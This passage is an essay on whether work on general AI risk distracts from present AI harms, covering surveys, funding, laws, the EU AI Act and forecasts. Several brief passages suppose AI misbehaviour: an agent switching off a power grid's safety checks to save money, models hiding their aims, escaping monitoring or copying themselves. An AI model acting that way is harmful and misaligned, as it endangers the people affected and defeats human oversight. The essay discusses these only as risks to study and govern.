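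In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risk was a small part of the reporting and that journalists wrote more about present, tangible risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, drew on existing evidence and message tests with 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting engagement. Concern rose more when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

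Reading five headlines is very different from living through years of books, summits and campaigns. People can also rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them, as they would when setting a budget. A minister who worries about both kinds of harm may still have time for only one bill. Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich.

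### Researchers and their papers

If work on general AI were crowding out research on present harms, papers on AI ethics should be scarce. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Ethics research clearly hasn't disappeared, although two of the twelve conferences specialize in it. Much of what they count as safety, such as making models reliable on unfamiliar data, also applies to present systems.

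Safety and ethics together made up only about 6 percent of the papers. A funder who wants more research on biased software could therefore recruit people who work on the other 94 percent, most of which deals with making AI work better. Gebru's group and the people who fear superintelligence both compete with that larger field for staff.

The two fields also collaborate little with each other. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. This figure slightly overstates the division, because just over half of the authors with two or more papers had done some work on both subjects.

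Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics discussed the other field. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and combined the concerns of both. The researchers then checked 272 of the papers themselves. Their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and they changed some of them after reading the model's explanations, so the exact counts are uncertain.

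The study found no substantial engagement with the other field in 95.4 percent of the ethics and safety papers. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's whole framing of the problem, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. Some of these papers argued that concern about general AI distracts from present harms.

Two fields that have little contact may still compete for the same grants, so this separation doesn't settle whether one displaces the other. But it suggests that few safety researchers would move to work on present harms if their field shrank. Someone who has spent years studying how models exploit errors in their reward signals is not an obvious choice for a project on the working conditions of content moderators.

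### Who pays for what

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the long-standing complaint from people who work on present harms that existential risk has "hijacked" the conversation and draws funding from urgent social problems. The paper also reports that some people on the other side dispute the imbalance.

Some recent funding figures support the complaint. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that a large funder, evidently Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. That is more than three times the average annual budget of Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that ten foundations announced in October 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the programme aims to give people a stake in AI's future and covers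 work, democracy, education, the arts and security. It has also started slowly. Its first pooled grants came to a little over $18 million, including $10 million for a later open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

These two programmes are only part of the funding, since governments, universities and companies also pay for research. Even a complete count would show only an imbalance, because safety funding displaces work on present AI harms only if its donors would otherwise have paid for that work. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so if it stopped funding work on AI, it might buy more malaria nets. That possibility supports Floridi's complaint about neglected poverty more than Gebru's complaint about neglected AI harms.

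The funding figures give little support to Floridi's other example, climate change. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropy for reducing climate risk was roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, at least 25 times what it committed to AI safety two years later. Coefficient Giving has an interest in making AI safety look underfunded, but the gap is so wide that it is hard to believe AI safety is drawing much money away from climate work.

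Humanity AI began more than two years after the *Nature* editorial, when warnings about extinction were already common. Public alarm about AI of every kind may have helped to raise the money, or the foundations may have wanted to counter the attention that general AI was getting. Either way, the total funding available for work on present harms was not fixed.

### What lawmakers did

Governments gave existential risk a prominent place in 2023, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a later warning from the House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally deal with global dangers, just as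 climate summits concentrate on warming rather than air pollution. That is only a partial answer, because disinformation also crosses borders.

Roytburg and Miller similarly complain that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 largely neglected bias and fairness. They overstate this, since the report has a section on bias and others on privacy and jobs.

Recent laws show little sign that concern about general AI has displaced action on present harms. In May 2025 the US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That September California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later it enacted another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.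 The EU's AI Act also addresses both present harms and risks from advanced AI. It bans practices such as social scoring and places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

The same governor signed both kinds of law within a fortnight, which is evidence against the claim that fear of future AI stops lawmakers from acting on present harms. Nobody can know whether these legislatures would have passed stronger discrimination laws if no one had mentioned extinction, though they might have.

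### Whether the people affected have a say

Gebru's complaint about who gets heard has received the weakest reply. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the signatories of a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk included academics, politicians, philanthropists and members of civil society, as well as executives. But her complaint is about migrants and gig workers, so the presence of professors and politicians doesn't answer it.

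Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide some evidence for Gebru's view. They found that the safety papers almost never used research methods in which affected people take part, while ethics researchers used them regularly. A grant for safety research is therefore less likely to pay for asking content moderators or benefit claimants what they need.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the point to whole countries. It quotes an earlier criticism that wealthy parties in the global North aim at "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya as an example of harm that began before large language models existed. The criticism resembles Floridi's "rich-world preoccupation", but it concerns harms of digital technology rather than a lack of clean water, so it bears more directly on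 what AI ethics should study.

However, governments and companies rarely consulted migrants or moderators even before anyone in power talked about superintelligence. Fear of general AI may have made this neglect worse, but ending the fear would not by itself give these people a say in decisions.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price thought the *Nature* editorial broke a basic rule of safety. Price (2023) states the rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price used to direct research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too has a professional stake in the question.

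His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials said they were "appalled" by the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

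Price roughly estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he argues that a risk to the whole human species should be lower than that before anyone dismisses it. He does not claim to know how large the risk from AI is, but he calls it "little short of reckless" for *Nature* to dismiss concern about it as "fearmongering" when leading scientists such as Stuart Russell took it seriously and the journal had nothing like the expertise to make that judgment.

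Price admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the Thiokol engineers had designed the parts they were worried about and nobody has yet built a general AI. The cases also differ in how much harm a false alarm does. Delaying the shuttle until a warmer day would have been a very small setback for NASA. Hospitals likewise accept many false alarms about heart attacks because an unnecessary test does limited harm. According to the distraction argument, false alarms about AI do substantial harm, and it falls on people who already suffer from AI. Price's case therefore works only if the charge of distraction is largely false or the danger is large enough to outweigh that harm.

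He answers that people should care about both kinds of risk, because good regulation has to deal with both and choices made now may limit what is possible later. He accepts that time and money are finite, but his rule establishes only that someone should look into a possible catastrophe, not whether that work should get 1 percent of the AI ethics budget or half of it. The rule is therefore a strong argument against *Nature*'s advice to "stop talking" about doomsday, but a very weak one against talking about it less.

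### Whether fear of AI serves AI companies

Critics reply to Price's appeal to experts that many of the people issuing the warnings also sell AI. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, make this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that corporate laboratories use talk of existential risk to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. The *Nature* editorial adds that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine attracts investors.

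The advertising part of this argument is plausible, because software that might outwit humanity also sounds capable of useful work, such as doing a company's accounts. Swoboda and colleagues object that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, but the risk of lung cancer never made cigarettes more attractive to buyers.

The claim about regulation has mixed support. Hanna and Bender cite the promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call "toothless". The promises were voluntary, but they went beyond distant catastrophes to include labeling AI-generated content and studying bias and threats to privacy. When California's legislature passed a binding bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Companies that wanted regulators to concentrate on future disasters should have welcomed the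 bill. Hanna and Bender could answer that the companies like to talk about catastrophe as long as doing so creates no legal duties, and the record of those two years fits that answer fairly well.

Companies can use the distraction argument too. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company that would have to pay for safety tests on its largest models has an obvious reason to prefer that view. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged the same year that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from telling regulators about safety risks. If true, this would count against the idea that fear of AI is good for business.

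Commercial motives are a good reason to check executives' claims, whichever danger they emphasize, but they don't show that a danger is unreal. They also can't explain every warning. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left his job at Google in 2023 mainly so that he could speak freely about the risks.

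## Whether the ethics of narrow systems should come first, wait or be combined with work on general AI

Even if concern about general AI takes little away from work on present harms, funders and ethicists still have to decide how to divide their effort. Some would put present systems first, some general AI, and others think much of the work serves both.

### The case for present systems first

Amazon once built software to rate job applicants and trained it on ten years of past CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the software had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". People who want to start with systems like this reason roughly as follows:

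1. These systems already harm people.
2. Researchers understand the harms and can reduce them.
3. People alive now have a claim to help that people who may live later do not have.
4. Nobody can yet do equally useful work on general AI.

Some people can reach the conclusion without all four premises. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention people who think today's problems have stakes as high as any in the future. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may also choose to work on AI and social justice without any view about when general AI will arrive.

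The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a harm can be well documented and still have no reliable fix. Amazon's engineers corrected the software for the terms they had noticed, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company abandoned it.

The third premise favours narrow systems less than its supporters think. If general AI arrives in the 2040s, as many surveyed experts expect, most people alive today will still be alive.

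Floridi ended his 2016 essay with five challenges that he thought deserved the attention superintelligence was getting:

- Make AI environment-friendly, and use it against evils such as poverty, war and ecological disaster.
- Make it human-friendly, so that it treats people as ends and never merely as means.
- Make its stupidity work for human intelligence, with everyone sharing the benefits of automation and society bearing the costs.
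- Make its predictive power serve freedom, so that marketing or policing does not undermine human dignity.
- Make it make people more human.

None of these depends on a forecast, and the last is too vague to guide research. They also apply to general AI as well as narrow systems. A machine that could do every job would make sharing the benefits far more pressing than it is now. Floridi's list is therefore more useful for deciding what AI ethics should protect than for deciding which systems to study first.

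### The case for general AI first

Bostrom gave the best-known argument for the opposite order in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which deals with existential risks in general, not only AI. Human extinction would cost the lives of everyone alive and also prevent all later ones. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. Then 10¹⁶ people could still live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth, in expectation,

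10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. If people settle other planets or live as computer emulations, the number becomes vastly larger. Bostrom concluded that anyone acting for the good of humanity should give priority to avoiding existential catastrophe.

To apply that argument to general AI, one has to add that AI is a large part of the risk, that research can reduce it, and that so few people do this research that one more researcher makes a big difference. Some supporters also expect general AI to solve present problems or to change society so much that they no longer matter.

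The claim that safety research is neglected was stronger in 2013 than it is now, because the field now has at least one very large funder and AI conferences publish almost as many papers on it as on ethics. The expectation that present problems will be overtaken also leaves out the people who have them now, since better software in 2036 will not help a woman whom biased software rejects in 2026.

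Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, points out an irony in this view, which starts from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. The same principle leads other people to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing, but someone who takes the long view may set that issue aside because its effects on the distant future seem small. Baum adds that, for such a person, general AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, and hardly with present AI.

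### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Bostrom himself had described the main difficulty with this kind of arithmetic in 2009, in a story about Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, and few people think he should hand over the wallet. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing it over the better bet.

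One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that this has an awkward consequence. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of life. She may swap it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then swap that for a hundred years with a 0.1 percent smaller chance, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them her chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. To avoid this, she must at some point refuse a tenfold gain because of a barely noticeable drop in probability.

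Thorstad, who doubts that machines will rapidly improve themselves, has questioned the size of the stakes instead. Suppose every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20 percent, the future is worth four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, raises that to 4.1. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *f* × *v*, so removing it completely adds just one century's worth. Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity gets through the present danger. Some of his supporters believe this, partly because they expect a well-controlled superintelligence to help prevent other disasters.

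The case for work on general AI also need not rely on tiny probabilities or the distant future. In Wave 9 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. The median expert gave it a 1 percent chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. A tenth of today's population is about 800 million people, so even a 1 percent chance implies an expected loss of about eight million lives.

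This version is much easier to defend, but it no longer automatically gives priority to work on general AI. If a research programme lowered the chance from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. A malaria programme could plausibly save as many, depending on its cost. Nobody knows whether any particular project on general AI would achieve even that small a reduction.

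### Four dimensions in place of two camps

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the near-term and long-term labels with four dimensions, each a matter of degree: capabilities, impacts (how far into the future the effects reach), certainty and extremity. Capabilities and impacts are two ways of reading "near" and "long", while certainty and extremity are closer to people's reasons for choosing a subject.

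Three cases show the difference:

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Present | Mostly immediate | High | Serious for each person, limited for humanity |
| Lasting loss of privacy through present tools | Present | Decades | Medium | Could affect whole societies |
| Loss of control over a superintelligence | Far beyond the present | Permanent | Low | As high as possible |

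The two camps are likely to overlook the loss of privacy. If people get used to cameras that recognize every face, their children may never expect to walk through a city unobserved. This does not require advanced AI, yet it could be very hard to undo. Prunkl and Whittlestone focus most of their own research on the lasting effects of fairly modest systems because they think others have neglected this subject.

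The table depends on disputable judgements, such as how long the effects of biased hiring last. The dimensions also don't determine how to rank the cases, since a person who cares most about certainty will start at the top of the table and one who cares most about extremity will start at the bottom. They do make it easier to see whether people disagree about the judgements or about the ranking.

The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommends focusing on a middle ground, the effects that current research could have in 5 to 15 years. Work on present harms tends to be reactive. Parole software, for instance, drew wide attention only after journalists had exposed its racial bias. Work on human-level AI is too abstract to give much guidance for decisions today. The article suggests that the middle ground may contain problems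 that are concrete enough to prepare for but not yet entrenched.

### Three proposals for working together

Baum calls the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and thinks they are having the wrong argument. He would rather divide the field into "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for the benefit of society. Presentists and futurists who care about society could then work together on three things:

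- **Norms.** They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work.
- **Technical research.** Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which considers how to keep systems from causing unintended harm. One of its imaginary robots knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for cleaning.
- **Policy.** Governments could hire people who understand AI, whatever kind of AI comes next.

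Baum asks both sides to stop fighting over which effects matter most. He asks more of the futurists, though, because he advises campaigners to emphasize present AI, which interests more researchers and politicians. He hopes the norms people form around today's systems will last until advanced ones arrive, as norms against slavery have lasted. But an engineer who sincerely wants to benefit society can still not know whether to work on sentencing software or on superintelligence.

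*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the more modest proposal that people concerned with present AI and people concerned with advanced AI accept that they can learn from each other. It calls the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. It argues that those concerned with advanced AI should follow present debates, because the policies and collaborations that form now could affect what happens much later. Those concerned with present AI could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

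Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more practical proposal in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it, and another because it keeps an ecosystem healthy, but both can vote for the same law without settling who is right. Stix and Maas want the two camps to cooperate in this way on selected AI policies, keeping their own views but setting aside the underlying argument at least while they work on the policy.

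Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, name audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as possible areas for such an agreement. They themselves recommend ordinary risk management, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact. A chemical company, for example, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the possibility that its whole business model may fail, and its board wouldn't treat either task as a distraction from the other. The company can also recognize a risk and decide to tolerate it for now.

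### Where shared work runs out

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and could spend $6 million of it on projects both camps support. It still has to divide the remaining $4 million among projects that each address only one camp's concern, such as legal aid for rejected job applicants, or research on whether a model hides its aims, which is meant to help people control a superintelligence.

Both camps favour audits, but an agency with ten auditors still has to decide how many should look for discrimination and how many for dangerous abilities, because the two jobs require different tests. An auditor looking for discrimination compares how a system treats thousands of men and women. One looking for dangerous abilities might test whether the same system can help someone make a pathogen or escape monitoring.

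Sometimes the two aims conflict. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, outsiders can examine the model for bias and a few large firms have less control over the technology. But the company cannot take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Someone worried mainly about concentrated power and someone worried mainly about catastrophe may reasonably want opposite rules on publishing weights.

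Agreements of the kind Stix and Maas propose can also break down when the facts change. Two people might support a ban on autonomous weapons, one to protect civilians and the other to keep people in control of machines. If the weapons became more accurate than soldiers, the first person might stop supporting the ban.

Some critics reject any cooperation. Sætra and Danaher quote Bender's view that people who focus on extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Gebru and Émile Torres link the concern with extinction to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Such critics think that placing extinction on a chart beside discrimination concedes too much, because they regard choosing which risks to discuss as an exercise of power. Sætra and Danaher doubt that a shared chart would persuade these critics. The two sides might still be able to agree on a single law, since neither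 would have to accept the other's account of the future.

### The EU guidelines, from draft to law

The European Commission tested this kind of compromise in 2018, when it asked the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines for AI. The members included Floridi and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contained a passage on "potential longer-term concerns", with a warning that it had been "highly controversial" within the group. The final text of April 2019 kept the heading but little of the content.

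| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI, each with its own explanatory note | The same subjects and a few others, in a single footnote that adds that many people consider them unrealistic |
| Assessment | Perhaps very unlikely, but potentially very harmful | Uncertain, with a high impact |
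| Advice | Keep them in mind and spend resources on reducing the uncertainty | Keep them in mind and assess them regularly |

According to one of the draft's notes, conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and might need rights. According to another, a general AI that kept improving itself could drift away from human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that no other point caused so much discussion. Members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. The more than 500 people who had commented on the draft were just as divided. Most members accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree that general AI was one. Their opinions often did not follow the lines between industry, academia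 and civil society, so commercial interest explains the dispute poorly.

The group needed consensus, and every member eventually signed. Both people who thought general AI impossible and people who feared it could accept regular assessments. But the final text left out the advice to spend resources, the only part that would have burdened anyone. The guidelines' requirements for present systems were developed further. According to the European Commission, organizations tried out a list of practical questions based on them, and the group published the finished checklist in July 2020.

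The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems mainly by their area of use. Software that selects job applicants counts as high-risk, for example, but a spam filter does not. Sætra and Danaher objected in 2023 that the area of use is not enough to identify every risk. One customer may use a language model to sort CVs, for instance, and another may use it to write computer code, and its developer may not know about either use.

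By then ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and lawmakers added a separate chapter. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

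The Act's preamble lists both kinds of concern among the systemic risks, including harmful bias and disinformation as well as models that copy themselves or escape human control. European lawmakers thus reached an agreement that the expert group had failed to reach, and they did so without deciding whether machines will ever match people. The rules cover a model based on what it can do and how much computing power went into it. The computing threshold is crude because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing power, but the Commission can change it.

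Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties, if necessary by restricting a model or ordering its withdrawal. Some LEAP panelists saw this power as the earliest plausible route to a government restriction. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the forecast's terms because both models had already been released.

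### Whether the boundary still fits the systems of 2026

The expert group's draft said that all current AI was "domain-specific", or narrow, which was fair in 2018. That description does not fit Claude Fable 5.2, which can write software and control a robot but is not general AI by the surveys' definitions either. Asking whether narrow or general AI should come first leaves out such systems, which now matter most.

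The harms don't divide neatly either. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. These five received the most ratings of "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
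| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

None of these requires a machine that can do every human job, but all of them get worse as AI becomes more capable. People usually count deepfakes as a present harm and engineered viruses as a risk from advanced AI, though a single general-purpose model might help someone make both. The ratings don't settle what to work on first, because a researcher can be extremely concerned about false information but think nobody knows how to stop it.

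In Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The experts' median estimate was that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which combined with the 62 percent implies a chance of about 31 percent by that year.

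Fifty deaths is a low threshold compared with the end of humanity, and one airliner crash would meet it. Still, the causes that forecasters named most often fit neither camp's usual examples. They expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If an AI agent switched off a power grid's safety checks to save money, as in the earlier example, it would be both a present harm to the people without electricity and a small case of the loss of control that Good and Bostrom worried about.

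Forecasts for cybercrime show how closely the two kinds of problem are connected, because experts expect faster progress towards general AI to make this existing harm worse. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it progresses rapidly.

The old distinction between the ethics of narrow systems and work on general AI is still somewhat useful. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so work on controlling one is still speculative in a way that work on fraud or faulty power grids is not.

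### Policy that does not rest on a date

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a way to choose policies without a forecast of general AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and gained much more later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however quickly the models improve, because hospitals, courts and companies have to change how they work before they can rely on it.

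They don't think anyone can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. Instead they recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put much of the defence elsewhere, for example in email filters that catch fraudulent messages. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one of those developers fails.

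Much of this advice is useful whether general AI arrives in 2030, in 2090 or never. Manual controls for a power grid, for example, help if an operator makes a mistake, a hacker breaks in or an AI agent misbehaves. Campaigners who prioritize present systems and those who prioritize general AI could both support them.

The case against restricting developers depends more on forecasts, because it assumes that society will have time to adapt. That assumption is reasonable for hospitals and courts but more doubtful for cyberattacks, since a criminal can use a powerful model without the physical rebuilding that a factory might need. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and some LEAP panelists took this as a sign that models had already become dangerous enough to justify restrictions before release.

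Resilience also depends on people being able to recover afterwards, so it suits fraud, blackouts and even very large accidents but offers little protection against extinction or a permanent loss of control. A government that adopted all of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing such disasters, which would require at least a rough idea of how likely they are.
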